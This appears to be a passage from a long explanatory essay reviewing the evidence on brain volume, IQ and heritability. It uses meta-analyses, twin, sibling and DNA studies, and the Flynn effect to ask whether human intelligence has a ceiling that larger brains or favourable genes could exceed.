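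Writers who believe in a ceiling on intelligence usually don't base it on the differences between people. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* proposes that the laws of physics may keep the human brain from becoming ever more powerful. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* bases its ceiling on the idea that natural selection can no longer act on language-based intelligence beyond a certain level. Even if that is true, it would explain why evolution stopped, not why a brain couldn't be more intelligent.

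### Where the two cases disagree

Brain volume matters to the dispute because brains could be larger than they are. If people with larger brains score higher on IQ tests because the extra tissue helps them think, a brain larger than any today might do better still. But the link may instead arise because harmful mutations both shrink brains and lower scores, in which case it is just another sign of damage.

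The heritability of test scores determines how much of their variation either side can explain with genes. Even if someone could choose the best genetic variants, chance in development would limit what this could achieve for any one child. Studies of identical twins help to measure that chance.

The two sides disagree most about what happens when variants that raise intelligence are combined. Hsu expects the gains to continue far beyond the human range. Someone who takes Mitchell's view would expect many variants to be faults, and many others to involve trade-offs or to help only alongside particular other variants. The answer depends on the size of people's mutation load and on what happens to a brain as that load falls towards zero, and no living person is anywhere near zero.

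Exceptional ability is hard to explain on Mitchell's general view that unstable development causes deficits. He reports that males are overrepresented among people with extraordinary mathematical skill, and suggests that less stable development in males might occasionally produce very high ability. Bishop objects that this conflicts with his general view. She suspects that such people may have narrow gifts with weaknesses elsewhere, and would like studies to test them on a wide range of skills. If they were good at nearly everything, that would fit both a brain with unusually few faults and Hsu's account, in which they have an unusually large share of the favourable variants.

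## Brain volume and test scores

The idea that bigger brains are cleverer is older than IQ tests. In the nineteenth century the French neuroanatomist Paul Broca compared the weights of brains from different ethnic groups, sexes and occupations, and took weight as a measure of intelligence. He ranked white European men of "distinguished" occupation highest. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* attributes this ranking to the prejudices of his time. Researchers studying living people had to rely on tape measurements of the head, and often used school results in place of test scores. They could not measure living brains accurately until magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) arrived in the late 1980s.

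Lee Willerman and colleagues published the first MRI study of brain volume and IQ in 1991. The two correlated at 0.51 among their 40 college students, which would mean that brain volume explains a quarter of the variance in IQ. Estimates then fell as samples grew, as Nave, Jung and colleagues point out in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019).

Some of the later figures come from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and usually give the larger ones more weight. Michael McDaniel published one in 2005, and Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues published another in 2015. *Brain volume and intelligence* (Gignac and Bates, 2017) reanalysed part of the 2015 data, and *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2015 meta-analysis. The other figures come from UK Biobank, a health study that scans thousands of British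 volunteers in the same way. Nave's team used it, as did Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*.

| Year | Researchers | People studied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Willerman and colleagues | 40 students | 0.51 |
| 2005 | McDaniel | 1,530 healthy people | 0.33 |
| 2015 | Pietschnig and colleagues | 6,778 people, some of them patients | 0.24 |
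| 2017 | Gignac and Bates | about 2,300 healthy adults | 0.30 (0.39 with the best tests) |
| 2019 | Nave and colleagues | 13,608 adults over 40 | 0.19 |
| 2019 | Cox and colleagues | 18,426 adults aged 44 to 81 | 0.276 |
| 2022 | Pietschnig and colleagues | more than 26,000 people | 0.24 |

### Why the estimates differ

Chance could explain much of the first result. If the true correlation is 0.25, most studies of 40 people will find a correlation between −0.07 and 0.52, and Willerman's figure is at the top of that range. The high and low results of small studies would largely cancel out if researchers published all of them, but researchers and journals tend to prefer striking results. Pietschnig's team asked other researchers for unpublished results, and in 2015 reported an average correlation of 0.17 for these, compared with 0.30 for published ones.

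Gignac and Bates tested the published results for signs of manipulation. When researchers try one analysis after another until one passes the usual threshold for significance, their results tend to bunch just past it. The published results didn't bunch this way, so the correlation is almost certainly real, though selective publication could still have inflated it.

They also gave reasons why 0.24 might be too low. The 2015 analysis included patients, whose illnesses may lower their scores for reasons unrelated to brain volume. It also did not correct for samples, such as students, whose IQs vary less than the public's. Less variation lowers the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the IQs in a sample have an SD of 12 instead of 15, the correlation in that sample will be about 0.24.

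Gignac and Bates rated a study's testing as excellent if it used at least nine tests, covered at least three kinds of ability and took 40 minutes or more. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.21 in studies with fair testing, 0.32 with good testing and 0.39 with excellent testing. They concluded that the true figure is about 0.40.

The UK Biobank data support the claim that test quality matters, but not the correlation of 0.40. Nave and colleagues preregistered their study, publishing their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. They controlled for height, age, sex and social background, and for ancestry, since a group with slightly larger brains might also have had better schools. They found a correlation of 0.19 using the two-minute test described earlier, which is unreliable enough to reduce a true correlation of 0.24 to 0.19.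 Cox's team had previously found 0.177 with that test alone, and 0.276, give or take about 0.024, when they combined it with three others to estimate *g*.

Four short tests would count as good rather than excellent on Gignac and Bates's scale, so a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and scores on those tests doesn't refute their findings. But their figure of 0.39 for excellent tests comes from only 565 people in 13 samples, and small samples have exaggerated this correlation before.

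The 2022 meta-analysis addressed such disputes by calculating the correlation in every way that a reasonable person might choose, varying which studies to include and how to combine them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were 0.26 or less. The correlation was stronger for tests that measure *g* better and in healthy people, as Gignac and Bates had argued. A fair estimate is about 0.24 for the tests researchers generally use, and perhaps 0.3 for *g* if they could measure it without error.

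Newer results don't raise the figure. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (2025) combines three British studies totalling 38,379 people. An earlier version, *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, reports an association of 0.178 between *g* and the volume of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The association with *g* was stronger for cortical area (0.154) than for cortical thickness (0.073). *Plasma metabolites in early adulthood are associated with midlife cognitive performance* reports an association of 0.12 between total brain volume and test performance in CARDIA, an American study that has followed people from early adulthood into midlife.

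Many of these people were middle-aged or old, which matters for judging how much further intelligence could rise. Brains shrink with age and scores on many tests fall, so some of the link may reflect how much tissue people have lost rather than how large their brains once were. In UK Biobank, a set of brain measures that included signs of ageing explained 13.6% of the differences in *g* among older volunteers but only 5.4% among middle-aged ones. Shrinkage can't explain the whole link, though, because Nave and colleagues found similar correlations with volume in all their age groups, and the 2022 meta-analysis found one in children as well as adults.

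### Whether a larger brain raises scores

Brain volume and test scores can be correlated because something else affects both. A prosperous family may feed its children better, which helps their brains grow, and send them to better schools, which raises their scores. Comparing siblings removes most differences of this kind. If brain size itself affects scores, the sibling with the larger brain should tend to score higher.

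Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, compared 36 pairs of siblings and found a correlation of essentially zero between differences in brain size and differences in cognitive ability. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 0.33 either way, so the true correlation could be zero or as strong as in the general population.

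*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much more data. Among 1,022 people from an American brain-scanning project, the within-family correlation was 0.18 after correction for noise in the measurements. In a separate sample of 2,698 people from Minnesota, the correlation using head circumference instead was 0.19. These results settle the question that Schoenemann's team couldn't. Both correlations are about two thirds of Cox's 0.276, which also allows for noise in the tests, so perhaps a third of the usual link comes from differences between families.

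The family results also rule out an explanation based on who marries whom. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, variants for high ability and for large brains would come to occur often in the same families, even if neither affected the other. But a child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so siblings would inherit the two sets of variants independently. Lee and Morris (2025) use this argument in their review of genetic research on intelligence.

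Within a family, something such as an illness in one child could still affect both brain size and ability. Genetic evidence helps here, because if brain size affects intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise scores a little. A variant that raises scores need not enlarge the brain, since it could instead improve the connections between cells.

*Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) tested both predictions, using brain or head measurements from 47,316 people and test scores from 269,867. It found 24 genetic variants with a clear effect on brain volume, and for all 24, the version linked to a larger brain was also linked to higher scores. Of the 243 variants with a clear effect on scores, only 151 (62%) affected volume in the same direction, compared with about half expected by chance.

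The lopsided result also counts against one version of the view that differences in ability are noise. If harmful mutations generally shrank brains and lowered scores together, most variants that lower scores should go with smaller brains, but nearly four in ten don't. A narrower version could still be true, because the 24 variants may include minor faults in brain growth that lower scores by making the brain smaller.

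Lee and Morris call the link "probably causal", but warn that the neat pattern weakens in larger genetic studies, which pick up more variants that affect brain size. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions.

The genetic correlation measures how far the same variants influence two traits. Lee's team had estimated it at 0.41 between brain size and years of education, using head measurements from only about 10,000 people. Jansen and colleagues, with almost five times as many people, found 0.22 for education and 0.24 for intelligence. Squaring 0.24 gives about 6%, so nearly all of the genetic variation in test scores is unrelated to total brain volume. If someone combined the favourable variants that Hsu counts, most of the gain would have to come from changes other than a bigger brain.

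Several teams have used Mendelian randomisation, which treats the genetic variants people inherit by chance as a natural experiment. If variants that enlarge the brain also raise test scores, brain size probably affects scores. The method works only if the variants affect the outcome solely through the supposed cause, as Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure*. Under that assumption, they found that a larger brain leads to more education, higher income and a more prestigious job, but that higher social status does not enlarge the brain.

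The results for intelligence are harder to interpret. Jansen and colleagues found an effect of 0.154 from brain volume to intelligence, but also one of 0.139 in the other direction. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* also reports an effect of ability on the volume inside the skull. An adult's skull has stopped growing, so ability can't enlarge it. Ability might affect growth in childhood, but more likely some genetic variants influence size and ability separately, which violates the method's central assumption.

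Evidence from infants avoids part of this problem, because they haven't been to school and education can't have enlarged their heads. According to *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, genetic variants that give infants larger heads are also associated with higher intelligence, while variants for greater birth weight or length are not.

The evidence favours a small causal effect of brain volume on test scores. A brain one SD larger than a sibling's goes with a score roughly 2.7 points higher. Nobody has shown how the extra volume helps, a gap that Deary and colleagues also note.

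### Brains that don't fit the pattern

Cox and colleagues cite a 1.41 SD difference in average brain volume between men and women, but little or no difference in average intelligence. If a larger brain always brought the usual increase in scores, men would average about 5 points more than women.

None of the three groups studied in *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* (Sandu, Waiter and colleagues, 2022) had the 5-point male advantage. In a group from Mysore, India, aged 20 to 22, the men's brains were 13% larger on average, and the women scored about 3 points higher. In a group from Aberdeen in their early sixties, the men's brains were 12% larger, and the women scored almost 4 points higher. Chance could explain both differences in scores. Among 6,659 UK Biobank volunteers, the men's brains were 11% larger and the men scored 2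 points higher, a gap too large to be chance in a sample that size. But the volunteers aren't a random sample of the public, and the choice of tests can shift a small difference in favor of either sex.

Sandu's team also found a stronger link between volume and *g* in women than in men, though Cox's and Nave's teams, with larger samples, found no difference. Even if the link is equally strong in both sexes, the difference in volume between men and women doesn't predict a matching difference in *g*. Sandu's team mentions that women have a thicker cortex, and more complex folding in two regions. Cox's team suggests that features like these might compensate for a smaller volume. If so, human development can produce the same ability in brains whose volumes differ by more than a tenth.

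Megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain grows abnormally large, is a stronger counterexample. Children who have it often have epilepsy or an intellectual disability. Mutations in AKT3, a gene that helps control cell growth, can cause it. Jansen and colleagues linked the same gene to ordinary differences in brain volume. Of the 343 genes they linked to volume, 89 can cause a disorder when a single severe mutation disrupts them, about one and a half times as many as expected by chance. Nawaz, Einarsson and colleagues (2022), in *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume*, note that many of the rare variants that affect head size raise the risk of intellectual disability.

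So slightly faster growth is associated with slightly higher scores, while greatly disturbed growth often leads to a diagnosis of disability. These mutations disturb much else in the brain, so this doesn't prove that size itself is harmful beyond some point. But brain size is a poor guide to ability unless one knows how the brain became large. More ordinary enlargement may have drawbacks too. Nawaz's team found that common genetic variants for a larger head are associated with a higher risk of Parkinson's disease, though also with a lower risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

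The best-known exceptions are famous people. Writers usually give the weight of the Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain as about 2,010 grams. The French novelist Anatole France's brain weighed only about 1,020 grams, and Einstein's weighed 1,230, compared with perhaps 1,400 for an average man. France died at 80 and Einstein at 76, so both brains had probably shrunk with age.

These cases are consistent with a correlation of 0.24. If the SD of brain weight is 10%, or 140 grams, Turgenev's brain was about 4.4 SDs above average, and people with brains like his would have an average IQ of about 116. The average would be about 90 for people with brains like France's and about 96 for people with brains like Einstein's. IQs within each group would still vary almost as much as they do in the general population. An IQ of 145 or more would occur in about one in 1,000 people with average-sized brains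 and about one in 12,000 people with brains as small as France's, so a gifted person with a very small brain is rare but quite possible. People also remember such cases because they are surprising, and overlook unremarkable ones.

### Extending the line to a chimpanzee

It is harder to say whether a brain larger than any human's would be more capable. The obvious approach is to extend the line that fits living people. Brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10% and IQ has one of 15 points, so with a correlation of 0.24, a brain 10% larger than average goes with 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 more IQ points on average.

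Extending the line to much smaller brains gives an implausible result. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, which puts it 67%, or 6.7 SDs, below the human average. At 3.6 points per SD, the line gives a chimpanzee an IQ of 76, 24 points below the average person. About one person in twenty scores that low or lower. Such people talk, make friends, cook and often hold jobs, while no chimpanzee has learned a human language.

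Counting brain volume in proportions rather than equal steps still gives implausible predictions. The chimpanzee's gap of roughly 12 steps of 10%, calculated earlier, would give it an IQ a little under 60, and people with that score can still talk. The original line would even give a person with no brain an IQ of 64, because an empty skull is 10 SDs below average.

The line fails for chimpanzees because it describes people, whose brains share one design and differ modestly in volume, whereas a chimpanzee differs from us in many other ways. Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Don't Mean Higher IQ* attributes most of the difference in intelligence between species to brain structure. The sperm whale has the largest brain and the shrew has one of the largest for its body, but neither is the most intelligent animal.

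Across primate species, absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability better than brain size relative to body size does, according to *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*. This evidence is shaky, because the comparisons of ability are neither accurate nor comprehensive, and body size alone predicted ability even better than brain size did.

Lee and colleagues think their results somewhat support the idea that natural selection for intelligence made our ancestors' brains larger. That fits the primate evidence and a slope of a few IQ points per SD of brain volume, since even a small advantage can produce a large change over thousands of generations. But as their brains grew, our ancestors also accumulated other changes that made use of the added size, so we can't tell from the slope among living people how much of the final difference in intelligence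 was due to size.

### A genius as a brain six times larger

The LessWrong essay *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) uses the same slope to express a genius's ability as an amount of brain, in order to compare the range of human ability with the growth of AI models. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.

The calculation starts with the number of neurons in the cortex, which varies between people with a standard deviation of 10% to 17%. By tickybob's reading of the literature, differences in the volume inside the skull account for 5% to 15% of the variance in test scores, and volume is a fairly good proxy for the number of neurons. In the essay, tickybob then asks how much neuron number would have to vary to produce the range of intelligence we see if it were the only cause of the differences.

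If neuron count explains 5% of the variance, its SD would have to be √(1 ÷ 0.05) = 4.47 times larger to explain all of it, or 76% instead of 17%. The most able of 10 billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above average, so that person would need 6.5 × 76% = 494% more neurons than average. That is 5.9 times the average number, or "roughly 6x".

In the type of neural network that most AI language models use, six times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) require about 36 times as much computation. That is 1.5 orders of magnitude, which tickybob puts at slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. From this, tickybob infers that AI would need at most a few years to go from ordinary human ability to far beyond it, but admits that the essay's model is a toy and "easy to poke holes in".

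The biggest weakness of the calculation is how far it extrapolates. A 5% share of the variance in IQ corresponds to a correlation of 0.224, so each SD of neuron number goes with 3.4 IQ points. A person 6.5 SDs above average in IQ is 97.5 points above it, which at 3.4 points per SD would take 29 SDs of neuron number. The calculation therefore assumes that the relationship stays linear over that whole range. Cox and colleagues excluded the few brains more than 4 SDs from the average, and even Turgenev's was only a little more than 4 SDs from it.

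Extrapolating below the average with the same inputs gives results as strange as the chimpanzee's IQ of 76. A person with no cortical neurons would be 5.9 SDs below average (100% ÷ 17%), and the line predicts they would score only about 20 IQ points below average. Since the line is that wrong 6 SDs below the average, there is no reason to trust it 29 SDs above.

Oddly, the answer also grows as brain size matters less. The genius would need 12 times the usual number of neurons with the lowest correlation in the 2022 meta-analysis, 0.10, and four times with the highest, 0.37. If neurons had no effect, the answer would be infinite. So the figure of six mostly reflects how little of the variation in ability comes from size, and it doesn't measure what a brain six times larger could do. An actual genius would get most of the advantage from something other than extra neurons. With a correlation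 of 0.224, people 6.5 SDs above average in IQ should have, on average, about 25% more neurons than other people.

Readers of the essay raised related objections. Raphael Roche pointed out that an AI model can go from no ability to a great deal during training without any change in its number of parameters, and suggested that people likewise differ mainly in how their neurons connect. Another reader, niplav, proposed that the ingredients of intelligence might multiply instead of adding, so that a serious shortage of one would severely lower the total. tickybob replied that the bell curve of test scores is evidence for adding. But another commenter noted that test publishers fit scores to a bell curve on purpose, so the curve doesn't show whether the ingredients add or multiply.

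### What the slope says about larger brains

The slope is a reasonable guide within the range where scientists have measured it. A person whose brain is 40% larger than average, about as large as healthy human brains get, might expect to score 14 points above average, or 11 on the figures from siblings. That would be a substantial advantage but far short of genius. These estimates apply only to brains that grew large through the usual mixture of small influences, not through a mutation like those that cause megalencephaly.

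Beyond that range, a larger brain might do better or worse than the line predicts. It might do better if volume is only a rough proxy for what matters. Suppose, for example, that ability depends on the number of neurons in a few regions, that volume matters only through that number, and that the two correlate at 0.5. The number of neurons would then correlate with ability at 0.48, so one more SD of it would bring 7.2 points, twice as much as one more SD of volume. Enlarging the whole brain would enlarge those regions too, so it could help more than the slope implies. The line also puts chimpanzees much closer to us in ability than they are, which is consistent with this.

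A larger brain might also do no better than ours. Men's brains are more than a tenth larger than women's without a matching difference in scores, so more tissue doesn't always bring more ability. Scans of living people can't show which possibility is right, because nobody has a brain far outside the human range. Experiments that breed animals for larger brains come closer to a direct test.

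## How much of the spread in test scores is inherited

Brain volume explains about 6% of the differences in people's test scores. Genes explain much more, though estimates for cognitive ability range from 14% to about 80%, depending on the method. Neither Hsu's nor Mitchell's account can explain more of the spread than the share due to genes.

### Twins and adoptees

Identical twins grow from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same DNA. Fraternal twins grow from two eggs and share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, as other siblings do. If identical twins raised together have more similar test scores than fraternal twins raised together, researchers attribute the difference to the extra DNA that identical twins share.

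Plomin and Kawakami's *Nature, nurture and nonshared environment in cognitive development* gives the average results of 34 studies from before the 1980s. The IQs of identical twins correlated at 0.85 and those of fraternal twins at 0.58. Fraternal twins share half of the genetic effect, so the gap of 0.27 reflects only the other half, and heritability is twice 0.27, or 54%. Another 31% of the variance comes from the homes, schools and other surroundings that twins share, which brings the total to the identical twins' 0.85. The remaining 15% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors in the tests.

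Adoption studies separately test the effect of a shared home. Adoptive siblings are no more related than strangers, so any similarity between them should come from growing up together. One study found a correlation of 0.33 between adoptive siblings' test scores at an average age of 8, but only 0.02 in the same children ten years later. Twin studies show the same decline, with shared surroundings accounting for 32% of the variance in children, 8% in teenagers and none in adults. Plomin and Kawakami conclude that the family and school that siblings share have little lasting effect on general ability, at least among the kinds of families that volunteer for research. Neglect and abuse could still do lasting harm.

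Identical twins who grew up in different homes offer the most direct estimate of heritability. If they share nothing but their DNA, the correlation between their scores equals the heritability and doesn't need to be doubled. Horvath and Fabricant (2025) put this correlation at about 0.75 in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart*. The table compares it with the correlations for other pairs, including siblings reared apart (from Hsu's data) and ordinary siblings. The figure for ordinary siblings follows from the average gap of 12 points between them in Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ*.

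| Pairs | Correlation between their IQs |
|---|---|
| Identical twins reared together | 0.85 |
| Identical twins reared apart | 0.75 |
| Fraternal twins reared together | 0.58 |
| Ordinary siblings reared together | about 0.50 |
| Full siblings reared apart | 0.38 |
| Adoptive siblings, average age 8 | 0.33 |
| The same adoptive siblings ten years later | 0.02 |

Each method depends on assumptions that could be wrong. The doubling step assumes that identical twins don't lead more similar lives than fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this adds 0.10 to the twins' correlation, the true heritability is 2 × (0.75 − 0.58), or 34%. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability*, a blog review that defends twin studies, cites a test of this assumption in families where the parents were wrong about whether their twins were identical. The twins' resemblance matched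 their DNA rather than their parents' belief.

Accounting for marriage patterns raises the estimate. Spouses' IQs correlate at about 0.40, so fraternal twins probably share more than half of the relevant variants. If they share 65%, the gap of 0.27 between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins reflects only 35% of the genetic effect, and heritability is 0.27 ÷ 0.35, or 77%.

Studies of separated twins don't depend on either assumption, but the twins may share more than their DNA. A teaching page from Memorial University notes that adopted twins often go to families of similar social standing. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart IQ*, argues that the best-known study of this kind counted environmental influences as genetic. Joseph adds in *The 2023 Cremieux Reared-Apart Twin IQ Figure* that separated twins still share a birth date,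 which matters because average scores have risen over time. If scores rise by half a point a year and the twins in a study were born over 40 years, differences in birth year would account for about a seventh of the variance in IQ, though researchers can remove most of this by adjusting scores for age.

Schooling may matter too. Horvath and Fabricant sorted 87 pairs of separated twins by how similar their schooling was. The twins in the ten pairs with very different schooling differed by about 15 IQ points, according to ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals*, compared with about 17 for two strangers. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true gap could be close to the usual 8 points for separated twins.

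### Estimates from DNA

Researchers can also estimate heritability from people who aren't related. By chance, some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others, and heritability can be calculated from how much more similar those pairs' scores are. If heritability is 30%, the scores of strangers whose genetic relationship is 0.01, compared with about 0.5 for siblings, should correlate at only 0.003. A study of 300,000 people can detect such a small correlation because it contains 45 billion pairs.

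*Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects* (Hill, Arslan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the DNA method usually gives a heritability of about 30% for intelligence, compared with 50–80% from family studies. Geneticists call the gap "missing heritability". Either the DNA method misses some variants, especially rare ones, or family studies count some environmental effects as genetic.

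DNA evidence can also be misleading, because a variant can be associated with higher scores without causing all of the difference. The variant may be more common in a region with better schools. It may lead parents to read to their children, who benefit from the reading and also tend to inherit the variant. Or it may occur together with other helpful variants, because able people tend to marry each other.

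Comparing siblings largely removes these problems, as it did in the studies of brain volume. In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) studied 178,076 siblings, about 27,600 of whom had cognitive scores. For each variant, they compared each person's number of copies with their family's average. If one sibling has two copies and another has one, the average is 1.5, so the first is half a copy above it and the second half a copy below.

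The links between genetic variants and cognitive ability were 22% weaker among siblings than in the whole population, with a margin of error from 6% to 37%. The links were 47% weaker for years of education, but little or no weaker for most medical traits, such as cholesterol. The heritability of cognitive ability due to common variants was 0.24 in the whole population and 0.14 among siblings. This drop is larger than 22% because heritability depends on the square of the effects, and 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.24 is about 0.15. Anyone hoping to raise a child's ability by choosing variants needs the sibling figures, because choosing a variant that is merely more common in good school districts would have no effect.

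*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete DNA study so far. It used whole-genome sequences from 347,630 unrelated British volunteers and included 40 million variants, some as rare as one copy in 10,000. The researchers also estimated heritability from relatives in the same project, by measuring how quickly resemblance declines from siblings to cousins and more distant relatives. The sequences accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives across 34 traits.

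The result was lower for cognitive ability, which UK Biobank calls fluid intelligence and measures with the two-minute reasoning test described earlier. Its heritability was 33% from the sequences, give or take 5 points, and 40.5% from relatives, give or take 7. The sequences accounted for about four fifths of the heritability found in relatives, and the gap could be due to chance.

### Two readings of the same result

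The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that twin studies overestimate heritability roughly twofold. Three DNA-based methods, applied to different groups of people, each give an average heritability of about 30% across many traits, while twin studies of similar traits give 50–60%.

Gusev stresses how much the estimate for test scores depends on geography. Before correction, the sequencing estimates for education and fluid intelligence were 48–61%. They fell to 40–43% after Wainschtein's team adjusted for ancestry, and to 32–34% after the team also adjusted for where in Britain people were born. The same corrections barely changed the estimate for height. Gusev says nobody knows whether the corrections remove too little or too much, and he calls sequencing unrelated people the wrong tool for traits like education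 and fluid intelligence.

Defenders of the twin estimates say that an unreliable test makes heritability look too low, because random errors add to the variance in scores and genes can't explain them. The two-minute test has a reliability of 0.61. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* explains that dividing the measured heritability of 33% by 0.61 gives 54%, which is within the range from family studies. This correction is sound, and Gusev's article doesn't discuss it. A good IQ test, with a reliability of about 0.9, would show a heritability of 48%, not far from the older twin studies' 54%.

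But an unreliable test can't explain why twin studies also give higher figures for blood counts and kidney function. Astral Codex Ten concedes this, but adds that Gusev's side has no good explanation either, since people don't choose spouses by traits like white blood cell count.

Researchers disagree about why the cognitive ability of separated identical twins correlates at 0.75 when sequencing implies a heritability of only about 0.48 on a comparable test. Gusev's explanation is that the twins' environments are more alike than researchers assume. Genetic variants that matter only in combination could also explain the gap, because identical twins share every combination and unrelated people share hardly any. However, Wainschtein's team found no sign that such combinations matter much for most traits. Variants too rare for their analysis might also contribute.

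Hsu's argument depends on variants whose effects add up, so similar environments and combinations of variants wouldn't support it. Even the 0.48 may be too high for his purpose, because it comes from unrelated people. If comparing siblings lowered it as much as it lowered the estimate for common variants, it would be about 0.30. So additive effects probably account for between 30% and 50% of the variance on a good IQ test, though a large number of very rare variants could raise that share.

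Larger studies of siblings would do most to narrow this range. Siblings share half their variable DNA on average, but some pairs share 40% and others 60%. If heritability is 50%, test scores should correlate about 0.10 more strongly in the pairs that share 60%, whatever their parents or schools were like. Markel and colleagues used this method to estimate the heritability of cognitive performance at 75%, but the standard error was 20 points, so the result is compatible with anything above about 36%. They put the heritability of years of education at only 8%. Gusev cites the education figure but not the cognitive performance figure, which favours the other side.

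### The dispute in IQ points

The dispute over heritability looks smaller in IQ points because variance is in squared units. The standard deviation due to genes is 15 points times the square root of heritability, assuming that people with favourable genes don't also tend to have favourable surroundings.

| Heritability | SD due to genes | SD due to everything else | Genetic part of a 45-point lead, on average |
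|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.2 points | 12.5 points | 13.5 points |
| 0.5 | 10.6 points | 10.6 points | 22.5 points |
| 0.8 | 13.4 points | 6.7 points | 36 points |

A person whose genes are one SD better than average can expect to score 108 if heritability is 0.3 and 113 if it is 0.8. For people who score 145 (last column), a heritability of 0.3 means that genes account on average for less than a third of their lead over the mean. The rest comes from good schooling, luck in development and a good day at the test.

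The dispute therefore has little effect on Hsu's square-root argument. His maximum of 100 genetic SDs would correspond to 55 SDs of test score at a heritability of 0.3, and 89 at 0.8.

### How much is chance

Identical twins reared together differ by about 6 IQ points on average, while two strangers differ by 16.9. But if one person takes a test with a reliability of 0.9 twice, the two scores will differ by about 5.4 points on average, so most of the gap between the twins is measurement error.

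Chance in development, such as the irregular gene activity that Mitchell describes, can explain at most the variance left after accounting for the correlation between twins and for measurement error. For twins reared together, a correlation of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. Measurement error accounts for about 10%, which leaves 5%, or an SD of 3.4 points. For twins reared apart, the correlation is 0.75, and subtracting the same measurement error leaves 15%, or an SD of 5.8 points. Both figures also include the effects of accidents, illnesses and different teachers, and the second includes the effects of different families, so an SD of 3 to 6 points is a generous estimate for chance in development.

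Plomin and Kawakami give a much larger figure. They attribute half of the variance in adults to genes, 10% to measurement error and the remaining 40% to influences that siblings don't share. That 40% would be an SD of 9.5 points. But identical twins would then correlate at only 0.50, while even those reared apart correlate at 0.75. The mismatch is probably there because Plomin and Kawakami combine a heritability averaged over all ages with adult data on shared surroundings.

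Experiments on animals show that chance can matter even when genes and surroundings are the same. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) describes research on the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning. Researchers kept genetically identical fish in separate, identical tanks from birth. The fish swam at different speeds on the first day, and those differences predicted their speeds ten weeks later. The result makes Mitchell's account of developmental noise more believable, although it concerns swimming speed rather than intelligence.

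Two children given the same ideal set of genetic variants would probably still differ in their scores by about as much as identical twins do. That difference is small compared with the gains Hsu expects, and it also sets an upper limit on how much of the spread in human scores can come from chance events in development.

### Why heritability can't reveal a ceiling

Heritability describes the differences between people, so a change that affects everyone equally doesn't alter it. If everybody's score rose by 30 points, the SD would still be 15, and genes would explain the same share of the variance.

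Something like this happened in the twentieth century, when average scores in many countries rose by up to 3 points a decade. At that rate, an average person today would score about 130 by the standards of a hundred years ago. Psychologists call the rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Test publishers periodically reset the average to 100, which hides the rise. Joseph gives a faster rate, 5 points a decade, for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that uses abstract patterns.

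Genes can't have changed enough in three or four generations to cause the change in test scores, yet heritability stayed high. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* gives updated correlations of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, almost the same as in the older studies.

If heritability is 80%, the SD due to surroundings is 6.7 points, and 30 points is about 4.5 of those SDs. A century ago, only one person in 300,000 would by luck have had surroundings good enough to add 30 points. The changes that raised scores probably reached nearly everybody, as longer schooling did, so a 30-point rise for everyone would have looked almost impossible to someone judging from the differences between people at that time. Average years of schooling rose alongside scores worldwide between 1910 and 2010, though that is weak evidence that one caused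 the other.

The rise doesn't mean people became far more intelligent in general. An average person in 1920 was not as limited in everyday life as someone who scores 70 today, and part of the gain probably reflects practice with the kind of abstract problems on the tests.

Height is a cleaner example because practice doesn't affect its measurement. Wainschtein's team estimated its heritability at 71% from DNA sequences and 88% from relatives, yet Europeans gained the almost two SDs of height mentioned earlier. Nobody could have told from a heritability estimate that so large a gain was possible.

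In several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, the rise in scores has since reversed. Norwegian conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The same decline appeared between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families have children can't explain it. A biological limit would make scores level off, not fall, so the reversal isn't evidence that people have reached one.

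Two generations of the same families can differ greatly in test scores for non-genetic reasons, even when heritability is high in both. More generally, heritability within a population is not evidence about what causes differences between populations.

Heritability gives no information about genetic limits either. It leaves out DNA that is the same in everyone, however much changing that DNA might improve the brain. It would also be practically the same in Hsu's toy model whether or not the gains run out.

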